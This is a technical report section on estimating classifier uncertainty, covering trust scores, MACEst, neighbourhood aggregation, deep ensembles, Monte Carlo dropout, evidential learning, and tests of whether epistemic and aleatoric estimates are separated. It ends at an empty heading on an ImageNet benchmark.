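A prediction can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. Suppose two classes are thoroughly mixed in part of a plane, with seven examples of A for every three of B. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts A there and is wrong 30% of the time. Typical distances to the nearest example vary with the inverse square root of density, so the nearest B is on average √(7/3) ≈ 1.5 times as far away as the nearest A. Individual trust scores will vary a lot, but a typical one for the prediction A is around 1.5.

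In the worked example, an input at (2.6,2.6) also scores 1.5 for the prediction A. It lies in the gap between two classes that, as far as the remaining examples show, do not mix. A score of 1.5 can therefore correspond to a 30% error rate or a much lower one. The score also depends on the number of features, and with ten features the same mixture of classes would give a typical score of only about 1.1.

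The filter can also conceal aleatoric uncertainty. So far we have treated the stray at (5,4) as a mistake, but it may be a genuine case of A among the Bs. Suppose a new input is also at (5,4) and the classifier predicts B. With the stray removed, class B is 1 away and class A is 5 away, so the score is 5. If we keep the stray, the distance to A is zero and so is the score. A score of 5 is more sensible if the stray was mislabelled, but if it was genuine, the filter has removed the only evidence that the outcome there is uncertain. We can't tell which is true from the coordinates and the label, so somebody has to look at the case itself.

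In *MACEst*, Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021) interpret the trust score as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty and argue that it has no mechanism to account for aleatoric uncertainty. They reason that a large score means similar examples are close by, so the model has relevant data. This is only roughly right. Mixed classes pull the score down towards 1, so aleatoric uncertainty has some effect on it. The score of 2 at (−5,−5) also shows that a score can be fairly large without any similar examples nearby.

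Their experiment shows why they nevertheless preferred the trust score to ordinary confidence scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a random forest on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and recalibrated its confidence scores in four ways. On ordinary test digits, the confidence scores and trust scores ranked predictions similarly, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.81 (1 would mean identical order). They then gave the model 10,000 images of random noise. About 30% of the confidence scores were above 0.8, while 95% of the trust scores were at most 1.05, as the bound above predicts for inputs far from all the data. The experiment shows that the trust score does well on pure noise, but it gives little evidence about unfamiliar inputs that are closer to one class than to the others.

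### The experiments of 2018

Jiang and colleagues first tested the trust score on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used for benchmarking. They used neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. In each run they split the data at random into two halves, one for computing the trust score and one for testing it.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" compares scores on different scales by sorting the test predictions by each score and plotting the accuracy of those above each percentile. At the 80th percentile, for example, the curve gives the accuracy of the 20% of predictions with the highest scores. A second set of plots starts from the lowest scores and gives the share of predictions that were wrong. The trust score consistently did better than the confidence score in both kinds of plot. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the closest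 and second-closest class, which ignores what the classifier predicted.

A neural network was trained for progressively longer on a UCI dataset of handwritten digits, and both scores were recomputed at each stage. The trust score stayed ahead, but its advantage shrank as the classifier improved, since a second score adds less when the classifier is nearly always right.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" also tests the trust score on image classifiers. The networks were right on 99.07% of test images for MNIST, 95.45% for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 93.56% for CIFAR-10 and 70.48% for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). On the first three, the trust score gave little or no improvement over the confidence score. The paper describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

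High accuracy could explain the small gains on MNIST, but it can't explain the result on CIFAR-100, where the network was wrong almost three times in ten and there were plenty of errors to detect. The number of classes may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has only about 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and each prediction has 99 other classes that might have an example nearby. The paper limits its claims to data with a low or moderate number of dimensions.

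### An objection to the word "trust"

A conference reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper objected to the name "trust score". The reviewer argued that trust is a person's attitude towards something when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The score doesn't depend on the person using it. It can fall anywhere in a wide range, and neither a lay user nor an expert could tell from a value of 1.4 whether to rely on the prediction.

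Percentiles do not solve this, because they only rank predictions. A prediction at the 90th percentile doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer also thought it odd to compute percentiles from the test set, since a person with a single new case has no test set to rank it against. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still thought the paper was "onto something interesting" but cautioned against calling the score "trust".

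The objection is fair, but part of it is easy to fix. Someone with extra labelled cases can calibrate the trust score as they would a confidence score, turning it into an estimated probability. A later section covers the further step of choosing a cut-off for action.

Two reviewers also asked why the distances shouldn't be used to make the predictions, if they identify wrong ones so well. This question has more bearing on whether the method works. With two classes, reversing every prediction that scores below 1 would turn the classifier into the filtered nearest-neighbour classifier. The trust score is therefore most useful when the nearest-neighbour classifier makes different mistakes from the model. The other two reviews were favourable, though one of these reviewers admitted they hadn't followed all the proofs.

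### Neighbourhood aggregation

Xiong and colleagues compared the trust score with the confidence score on other data, and with their own method, neighbourhood aggregation. Their method finds the *K* nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance *d* into a similarity, e^(−*d*). It then feeds the similarities and the classifier's outputs into a small neural network that learns how to weight them. Training this network requires a separate set of labelled cases, which the trust score does not need.

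The results below are AUC values, averaged over five runs. Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scores would give 50%.

| Data | Classifier | Confidence score | Trust score | Neighbourhood aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Letters | random forest | 93.9% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
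| Letters | neural network | 90.7% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Satellite data | logistic regression | 88.1% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Satellite data | random forest | 90.3% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| Satellite data | neural network | 84.4% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Card default | logistic regression | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Card default | random forest | 68.9% | 59.7% | 69.3% |
| Card default | neural network | 69.0% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
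| MNIST | neural network | 90.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | neural network | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | neural network | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

On the three tabular datasets, the trust score beat the confidence score in only three of nine comparisons. Two of those three used logistic regression. We should expect a second opinion to help there, because logistic regression separates classes with straight boundaries while a nearest-neighbour classifier's boundaries can bend, so the two tend to make different mistakes. Random forests can already represent bent boundaries, and the trust score lost every comparison that used them.

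The trust score did worst on the card default dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone will miss a credit card payment. Much of the uncertainty in this task is probably aleatoric, since events such as losing a job may not appear in the records. Feature scaling is another possible explanation. For tabular data, the distances came from the original features, and this dataset has large sums of money alongside ages, so without standardisation the money would dominate the distances. We cannot tell from the results how much each explanation contributed.

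The trust score did better on images than it had in 2018. It clearly beat the confidence score on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and matched it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The networks were different, and if they were less accurate than those of 2018, the trust score would have had more room to improve on the confidence score. Either way, the original finding of little or no gain on images doesn't hold for every network.

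Neighbourhood aggregation matched or beat both scores in all twelve comparisons, sometimes by a very small margin. When Xiong and colleagues removed either the neighbour distances or the classifier's outputs, performance generally fell, so each adds information the other lacks. A simpler option is to look at the confidence score alongside the original trust score.

These tests used new cases from the same source as the training data, so they don't show how the method handles unfamiliar inputs. As an input moves away from all the examples, every similarity in the formula approaches zero and the result depends only on the classifier's outputs. At (−5,−5), for example, the similarity to the nearest example of class A is e^(−7.07), or less than 0.001. If the classifier is overconfident far from its training data, neighbourhood aggregation may be too.

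### MACEst

The trust score's other main successor tries to produce a probability. MACEst, the method that Green and colleagues propose, takes the nearest labelled examples to an input in each class and computes

uncertainty = *a* × Σ(*e*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) + *b* × Σ(*d*ᵢ/*i*)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*-th nearest example, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets that example wrong and 0 otherwise. The first sum represents aleatoric uncertainty and is large when the classifier gets examples close to the input wrong. The second represents epistemic uncertainty and is large when even the nearest examples are far away. Multiplying all the distances by ten divides the first sum by ten and multiplies the second by ten.

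Labelling the first sum "aleatoric" is generous, because it also includes mistakes that a better-trained model would avoid.

MACEst then compares the classes' uncertainties and converts them into probabilities. It chooses *a* and *b* to make the confidence in the predicted class as well calibrated as possible. The examples it searches should be separate from those used to train the classifier, because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training data. Another set of examples is needed for calibration. Green and colleagues found that they needed at least several thousand labelled cases in total.

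The MACEst paper compares its method with four standard ways of recalibrating a random forest's confidence scores, on seven datasets. On MNIST, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across groups of predictions) was 0.005 for MACEst and between 0.007 and 0.020 for the other methods. On 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to sort messages by topic, MACEst had a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result), at 0.109 against 0.079 to 0.083 for the others. The paper attributes the weak results on text to its simple way of measuring similarity between documents. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the paper concludes that any of the methods will probably do if new data are unlikely to differ much from the training data.

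MACEst has a clearer advantage when the data change. Green and colleagues added more and more noise to the test data until the classifier was right only about 10% of the time. The average confidence from the recalibration methods never fell much below 50%, while MACEst's fell along with the accuracy.

They also report that MACEst's confidence has a rank correlation of 0.964 with the trust score on ordinary digits and 0.841 on pure noise, while the recalibrated scores have correlations of about 0.1 or less. They take this as a sign that MACEst is trustworthy. But MACEst and the trust score both use distances to the nearest examples of each class, so they would agree to some extent even if both were wrong.

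MACEst may also share the trust score's problem with inputs like (−5,−5). Before converting the uncertainties into probabilities, it divides each class's value by the average over all classes. If the model has made no mistakes on the neighbouring examples, only the second sum is left, and this division cancels the overall scale of the distances. An input far from every class can then get the same confidence as a nearby one if its distances to the classes are in the same proportions. Very distant inputs still get low confidence, as in the noise experiments, because their distances to all the classes are nearly equal.

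### Recent uses and relatives

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) applies the 2018 score to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes instead of a single class and makes the set large enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. That frequency is an average over all inputs, so it can be 99% on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones. The paper uses the trust score to tell easy inputs from hard ones and bring the frequency closer to the target for both. The score suits this use because it only has to separate easier inputs from harder ones and doesn't have to be a probability.

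*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) applies a related idea to models that match pictures to written labels. Its method measures how similar a picture is to other pictures, as well as how well it matches the label. The best version improved AUC for detecting wrong predictions by 4.78% on average over the strongest alternative. The paper doesn't establish how the 2018 ratio would perform on such models, but its results suggest that comparing an input with examples can still add information to a modern model's confidence.

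Some unrelated methods have the same name. *TRUST* (2025) proposes a "TRUST score" that is high for typical images and low for unusual ones. Later sections of this report describe another score of that name for language models.

In the vision-language tests, the plain confidence score was also consistently better at detecting wrong predictions than several well-known methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Those methods look for unfamiliar inputs, but a model can also be wrong about a familiar one, for instance when two classes look alike.

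## Estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately

A low trust score shows that a prediction is doubtful, but not whether more training data would help. Determining that requires separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Most methods estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the model's own output, and epistemic uncertainty from how much that output varies across different models that fit the same data. Methods that need less compute use a single model and either measure how far the input is from the training data or train the model to output its epistemic uncertainty directly.

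### A network that predicts its own noise

A network that predicts a number, such as a price or a distance, normally outputs only its best guess. Kendall and Gal gave theirs a second output, a variance σ² for the noise around the guess, which is an idea that Nix and Weigend had published in 1994. Training adjusts both outputs to minimise the average of

loss = (outcome − guess)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

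The training examples don't need uncertainty labels. The first term of the loss penalizes errors less when σ is large, and the second penalizes a large σ. If a prediction is off by 20, for example, the loss is 9.6 with σ = 5, 3.5 with σ = 20 and 4.6 with σ = 100. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so over many similar examples the network learns how large its errors typically are.

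Examples with a large σ also have less influence on the guesses, which makes training less sensitive to noisy data. When Kendall and Gal added the noise output to their depth-estimation network, its average relative error fell from 0.167 to 0.149, although its root-mean-square error hardly changed. A classifier doesn't need the extra output, because its softmax probabilities already describe how uncertain the outcome is.

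The noise output adds almost no computing time. Its main weakness is that it counts the network's own errors as noise, as happened with the oscillating curve. Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025), in *HybridFlow*, report that the method is still widely used because it can be added to almost any network, but that training both outputs with one loss often overstates one kind of uncertainty and understates the other.

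Their alternative first trains a normalizing flow, a model that learns the whole distribution of outcomes by reshaping a simple distribution in reversible steps. A separate network then makes the prediction and estimates epistemic uncertainty. They report better results than existing methods on depth estimation, standard regression datasets and a model of ice sheets. Separate training keeps the two estimates from interfering with each other, but if the flow fits badly, its errors could still be counted as noise.

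### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout

A trained network uses one setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but many other settings might fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all of them. It starts with a prior distribution, chosen before seeing the data. It then multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that the setting gives to the training outcomes, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The settings that remain plausible make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are scarce. The amount of variation among these predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

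The rescaling step requires a sum over every possible setting of the weights, which is impossible for a network with millions of them. Practical methods therefore approximate the distribution. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the one closest to the true distribution. The Laplace approximation can be applied to a network that has already been trained in the usual way. It fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, often only those of the last layer, so it covers only settings close to the one that training found.

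Monte Carlo dropout is another approximation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, usually to prevent overfitting. People normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times. Kendall and Gal used a dropout rate of 20% and 50 runs per image. A single run took 150 milliseconds on their graphics card, so 50 runs would take about 7.5 seconds. If only the last few layers use dropout, only those layers need to be rerun, which takes much less computation.

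The variation between runs depends on the dropout rate as well as on the data. At a rate of zero, every run would be identical, so the epistemic estimate would be zero even for an input unlike anything in the training set.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a simpler method that doesn't need Bayesian inference. The method trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. The networks differ because each starts from random weights and goes through the training data in a random order. Each network outputs probabilities and is trained with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

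Deep ensembles are still the standard baseline for predictive uncertainty, according to *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026). Most have only five to ten members, because training and running ten networks takes about ten times as much compute as one. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) warn in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that such small ensembles are likely to miss some plausible models, which mainly affects the epistemic estimate.

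Some ensembles need less computation. In a subensemble, for example, the members share every layer except the last, so disagreement between them can't reveal errors that come from the shared layers. Members that start from the same pretrained network are also more alike, because they differ mainly in their random training order.

### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks all produce several predictions for the same input, so the same calculation works for all of them. For classification it uses entropy, which for class probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*:

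entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric estimate, because it is the uncertainty we would expect to remain if we knew which member was right. Mutual information is the epistemic estimate, because it is how much we would expect the uncertainty to fall if we found that out.

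Suppose two networks estimate the probability that an email is spam. If both give 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, their average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are epistemic. The ensemble's confidence score is 50% in both cases.

| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
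|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.79 and 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The third row shows that networks can disagree about which class is more likely and still have very little epistemic uncertainty by this measure.

For predictions of numbers, the calculation uses variance:

total variance = average noise variance + variance of the members' guesses

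Suppose three networks estimate the price of a house at 300, 310 and 320 thousand euros, and each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 20. The aleatoric variance is 20² = 400. The estimates differ from their average by 10, 0 and 10, so the epistemic variance is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 ≈ 67. The total variance is 467, which gives a standard deviation of 21.6. Removing all the epistemic uncertainty would only reduce this to 20, so collecting more sales records of the same kind would hardly improve the estimate.

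Kendall and Gal's formula divides by the number of members, as here. The usual small-sample correction divides by one fewer, which would raise the epistemic variance from 67 to 100. With so few members, it matters which version the software uses.

Both equations hold for any set of predictions, good or bad, so the fact that the parts add up doesn't show that each part responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. The next section covers tests of whether each part does.

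### The dispute over mutual information

Suppose only two models remain for a yes-or-no question, both equally plausible, and one gives yes a probability of 1 while the other gives it a probability of 0. Mutual information is then 1 bit, the highest possible value. If we instead know nothing, so that every probability of yes between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits and the aleatoric estimate is 0.72 bits.

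Wimmer and colleagues think this is the wrong way round, since someone who has narrowed the possibilities down to two knows more than someone who has ruled out nothing. One of their axioms for a good measure is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every probability is equally plausible. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

The axioms do not determine how much epistemic uncertainty the two opposite models should have. It would be small if we measured ignorance by how many probabilities are still plausible. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) uses a measure of this kind in a simulation, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into about 1,000 bins and calculating the entropy over them. Complete ignorance scores 9.97 bits, and two equally plausible values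 would score 1 bit.

However, another of Wimmer and colleagues' axioms requires that spreading out the plausible probabilities without changing their average never reduces epistemic uncertainty. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are as spread out as possible around an average of 0.5, so the two opposite models must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as complete ignorance. Both axioms can hold only if both cases have the maximum epistemic uncertainty.

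The paper also claims that mutual information violates the spreading axiom, but this seems mistaken. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading probabilities around a fixed average can only lower the average entropy of the members, which raises mutual information. The paper's example compares distributions with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

High mutual information is a good sign that learning more would help with a prediction, but it doesn't measure how much more data we would need. With the two opposite models, a single labelled example shows which one is right and removes all the uncertainty. Under complete ignorance, a single "yes" only moves the estimated probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

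The 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty are harder to defend. They seem to imply that most of the model's uncertainty is permanent, even though the model has seen no data. This would be right on average for coins from a factory that makes every possible bias equally often. But someone who knows nothing about a coin has no reason to assume it came from such a factory. The coin might have two heads, in which case none of the uncertainty would be permanent.

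Wimmer and colleagues found a similar problem in trained networks. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, which should leave the true aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. In three of four experiments, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. An aleatoric estimate from a small training set can therefore include uncertainty that more data would remove.

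They also object that mutual information depends on where the probabilities lie. The pairs 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.79 and 0.99, are equally far apart, but in the table the second pair has three times as much epistemic uncertainty. Measuring disagreement by variance avoids this, since both pairs have a variance of 0.01. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) therefore proposes calculating uncertainty separately for each class, and variance is one way to do so. But variance doesn't satisfy the axiom about ignorance either, since it is 0.25 for the two opposite models and only 0.083 for complete ignorance.

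Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, argue that the dependence on location is useful. If a class has an average probability of 1%, the variance of its probability can't exceed 0.0099, however much the models disagree. Variance therefore makes disagreement about rare classes look negligible. Toure and Stephens divide each class's variance by twice its average probability, and the sum over classes is approximately the mutual information. In the spam example, raising the spam probability from 0.79 to 0.99 cuts the chance that the email is legitimate from 21% to 1%, which is arguably a bigger change than raising it from 0.4 to 0.6.

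They tested this on photographs of eyes with different grades of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Withholding the predictions with the most epistemic uncertainty about severe grades reduced their measure of missed severe cases by 34.7%, compared with using mutual information to choose which predictions to withhold. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because mutual information doesn't account for which grades are dangerous.

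Another response to the dispute is to replace the distribution over probabilities with a credal set, a set of probabilities that all count as possible. If the predictions of an ensemble's members range from 0.01 to 0.99, the credal set can be that whole interval, with no claim about which values in it are more likely. In Hofman and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, some of the best methods used credal sets and others used distributions. Toure and Stephens found that the quality of the Bayesian approximation mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. Mutual information is therefore a reasonable default for someone with a good ensemble, as long as they don't take a low value as proof that the model has learned enough.

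### Density in a network's feature space

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) estimates both uncertainties with one network and one run per input. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's examples in one of the network's internal layers. An input has high epistemic uncertainty if the combined density of these distributions is low at its position. The entropy of the softmax output serves as the aleatoric estimate, but it is reliable only when the density is high. The paper reports results on a par with deep ensembles.

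Density avoids the trust score's problem with inputs that are far from every class. In the last section's worked example, the input (−5,−5) had a trust score of 2, while (3,3), halfway between the classes, scored 1. If we fit a Gaussian to each cluster, leaving out the stray example, both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The density at (3,3) is then about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times the density at the centre of class A, and at (−5,−5) it is about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ times. Both inputs are clearly unfamiliar, (−5,−5) much more so.

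The method, like a trust score computed from an internal layer, works only if that layer keeps familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* therefore trains the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, and uses residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains that spectral normalisation stops meaningless changes to an input from moving it far in the internal layer. Without these precautions, a density estimate may be less reliable.

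Density also doesn't measure whether the network learned the right rule from its training examples. If a region has many training examples but the network fits them badly, the density there is still high, so the epistemic estimate is low. The method is therefore better at detecting missing data than at detecting a poor training scheme.

### Evidential learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained a single network to output its epistemic uncertainty along with its prediction. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If there are *K* classes and the parameters add up to *S*, then

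probability of a class = (evidence for that class + 1) / *S*

vacuity = *K* / *S*

Vacuity measures the lack of evidence. With two classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 50% and vacuity is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 50% but vacuity is 0.02. Vacuity therefore shows whether a probability of 50% is based on a lot of evidence or none.

It is hard to train the network to output the right amount of evidence, because the training labels show which class was right but not how uncertain the network should be. Bengs and colleagues proved that common ways of training such networks fail for this reason.

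Their proof uses a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads. The network has to report a distribution over θ, and the simplest training method averages an ordinary loss over that distribution. With squared error, and with *y* equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this gives

average of (θ − *y*)² = (average θ − *y*)² + variance of θ

Any variance in the reported distribution increases the loss, so it is always best to report a single value of θ with complete certainty. After one head and one tail, reporting exactly 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25, while reporting every θ as equally plausible gives 0.33. The best report would be the same after a million heads and a million tails. This result holds for every convex loss, including the log loss that most classifiers use.

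Evidential methods usually add a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from complete ignorance. Bengs and colleagues show that this doesn't solve the problem. Complete certainty still gives the lowest loss if λ is too small, and if λ is too large, the network is expected to keep reporting uncertainty about θ even with unlimited data. Their theorems may leave a gap between these two ranges of λ, though Bengs and colleagues argue that a more careful proof could narrow it.

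The penalty also applies to each training example separately, so its total grows with the data. A Bayesian prior, by contrast, applies once to the whole dataset, so its influence fades as data accumulate. The epistemic uncertainty that an evidential network outputs therefore depends heavily on the choice of λ.

In the paper's simulation, with λ = 1 and 100 tosses of a fair coin, the reported distribution had an entropy of 8.19 bits out of a possible 9.97. With λ = 10 and 1,000 tosses, it was again 8.19, so a tenfold increase in λ cancelled out a tenfold increase in data. For a given λ, the entropy fell as the number of tosses grew, which shouldn't have happened if the penalty applied to every toss, so the simulation apparently applied it only once to the whole sample. The results therefore show that λ sets the scale of the uncertainty, but they don't demonstrate the more serious failure described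 by the theorems.

Later work on evidential learning partly addresses these objections. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high epistemic uncertainty away from the training data as an intended result of the prior and the penalty. This could help flag unfamiliar inputs, but it means the uncertainty is there because the designer put it there. Prior networks, a related method, train on unfamiliar examples as well as ordinary ones, according to *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023). The network can learn epistemic uncertainty from these examples, but someone has to guess in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* adds a density estimate from an internal layer, so the method's epistemic uncertainty no longer comes from the loss alone.

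Hofman and colleagues' benchmark gives little support for the argument that the amounts needn't be accurate as long as they rank inputs correctly. On ImageNet, the original evidential method and posterior networks, a version that already uses density, did worse than an ordinary single network at identifying predictions likely to be wrong, and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. The benchmark mostly used the settings from each method's original paper, so better tuning might help. Hüllermeier worked on both the benchmark and the proof, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

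### Which method to use

In the same benchmark, an ordinary single network was hard to beat at identifying predictions likely to be wrong on familiar kinds of images, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting images very different from the training data. An epistemic estimate may therefore add little when only familiar inputs are expected, but it is probably worth the ensemble's extra computation when very different ones are likely.

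| Situation | Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting numbers from familiar inputs | Network that predicts its own noise | Almost none | Counts its own errors as noise and gives no epistemic estimate |
| Unfamiliar inputs are likely and there is enough computing power | Deep ensemble with mutual information or variance | Five to ten times the training and running cost | Members can all make the same mistake |
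| The network already has dropout and predictions can be slow | Monte Carlo dropout | Up to 50 times the running time for 50 runs | The estimate depends on the dropout rate |
| The network is finished and has no dropout | Laplace approximation | An extra fitting step after training | Covers only models close to the trained one |
| Predictions must be fast and the main worry is unfamiliar inputs | Density in an internal layer | One run, but the network needs suitable training | Misses errors where training data are plentiful |
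| Some classes are rare and dangerous | Toure and Stephens' split by class, added to an ensemble or Bayesian network | Almost none beyond the repeated predictions | Less accurate when a class's average probability is close to zero |
| Only one run is possible and there are unfamiliar examples to test on | Evidential learning | One run, but a special loss function | The penalty weight affects how much uncertainty it reports |

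## Testing whether the two estimates are separate

To find out whether each estimate responds only to its own kind of uncertainty, we have to change one source of uncertainty and see which estimate moves, or compare the estimates with evidence from outside the model. Each common test can expose a bad estimator, but a useless estimator can also pass it.

### Changing the training data

The simplest test is to retrain the model on a random half or tenth of its data. The epistemic estimate should rise and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same. Kendall and Gal's depth network passed this test, but in three of Wimmer and colleagues' four experiments the aleatoric estimate was too high when data were scarce.

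When testers shrink the training set to check that the epistemic estimate rises, they usually average the estimate over many inputs. An estimator that ignores the input and always outputs 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, would pass this test even though it can't tell a familiar input from an unfamiliar one. A more demanding test removes all examples of one kind, such as photographs taken at night, and checks that the epistemic estimate rises most for inputs of that kind. Neither test detects a model class that is too simple.

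The matching test for aleatoric uncertainty replaces some training labels at random. If two classes were perfectly predictable and a tester flips 10% of the labels, the true aleatoric uncertainty rises from zero to 0.47 bits everywhere, so the tester knows both the direction and the size of the correct change. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) objects that random flips imitate real ambiguity poorly, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce them perfectly. Uniform noise doesn't test the hard part in practice, which is finding out which inputs are ambiguous.

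Label noise also raises epistemic uncertainty a little, as it should. When we estimate an average from *n* measurements with noise variance σ², the variance of our estimate is σ²/*n*, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples it. An epistemic estimate can therefore rise somewhat in this test without being contaminated by aleatoric uncertainty.

### Consistency and orthogonality

De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *How Disentangled Are Your Classification Uncertainties?*, run both tests and examine both estimates in each. They require each estimate to respond to its own source of uncertainty (consistency) and not to the other source (orthogonality).

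Three hypothetical estimators show why we need both requirements. The first outputs total uncertainty as both its epistemic and its aleatoric estimate, the second outputs the same two constants for every model and input, and the third works as intended.

| Estimator | Epistemic rises with less data | Aleatoric stays put with less data | Aleatoric rises with label noise | Epistemic stays put with label noise |
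|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, reported twice | yes | no | yes | no |
| Two constants | no | yes | no | yes |
| Separate estimates | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Both estimators are useless for telling the two uncertainties apart, even though the first is perfectly consistent and the second is perfectly orthogonal. De Jong and colleagues' disentanglement error combines failures of consistency and orthogonality into one number, so neither estimator can score well on it. They compared two common ways of splitting a classifier's uncertainty and found that, in both, each estimate still contained a good deal of the other kind of uncertainty.

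A single number makes it easy to compare methods or tune a setting such as the dropout rate. However, requiring strict orthogonality is slightly too demanding, because noisy labels do make a relationship harder to learn. We would need to know how correlated the true uncertainties are before attributing any remaining correlation to an estimator.

### Annotators and unfamiliar inputs

Another way to check an aleatoric estimate is to ask several people to label the same inputs. A good estimate should be high on the inputs they disagree about. Unlike label flipping, this tests whether the estimator can find the ambiguous inputs in real data.

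A few annotators give only a rough estimate of how ambiguous an input is. If an image is a toss-up between two labels, five annotators will all agree about one time in 16, and four will agree one time in eight. Disagreement can also come from inexperience, which training the annotators better would fix. And annotators judge what an input looks like, which isn't always what the model is supposed to predict. Four radiologists may agree that a lump looks harmless even though biopsies would show that a tenth of such lumps are not.

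The most popular check for epistemic uncertainty mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones and measures how well the estimate separates them. The usual score is again AUC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input has a higher estimate than a random familiar one. The result depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. For example, an estimator that responds only to blur will score very well if the unfamiliar inputs are blurred photographs.

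An unfamiliar input also doesn't always have high epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model needs only a single cut-off somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. An input of 5 would be far outside its training range, but every plausible cut-off gives the same outcome. If the model class is right, a perfect epistemic estimate would be zero there and would fail the test.

The aleatoric estimate is harder to interpret on such inputs. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022) found that learning one uncertainty affects the estimate of the other, and that aleatoric estimates are unreliable outside the training data. This unreliability is unsurprising, because a network learns its noise estimate from examples. A network trained only on sharp photographs has had no chance to learn how uncertain the label of a blurred one is. A high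 aleatoric estimate is therefore not a good reason to conclude that more data would be pointless until someone has checked that the input resembles the training data.

### The ImageNet benchmark

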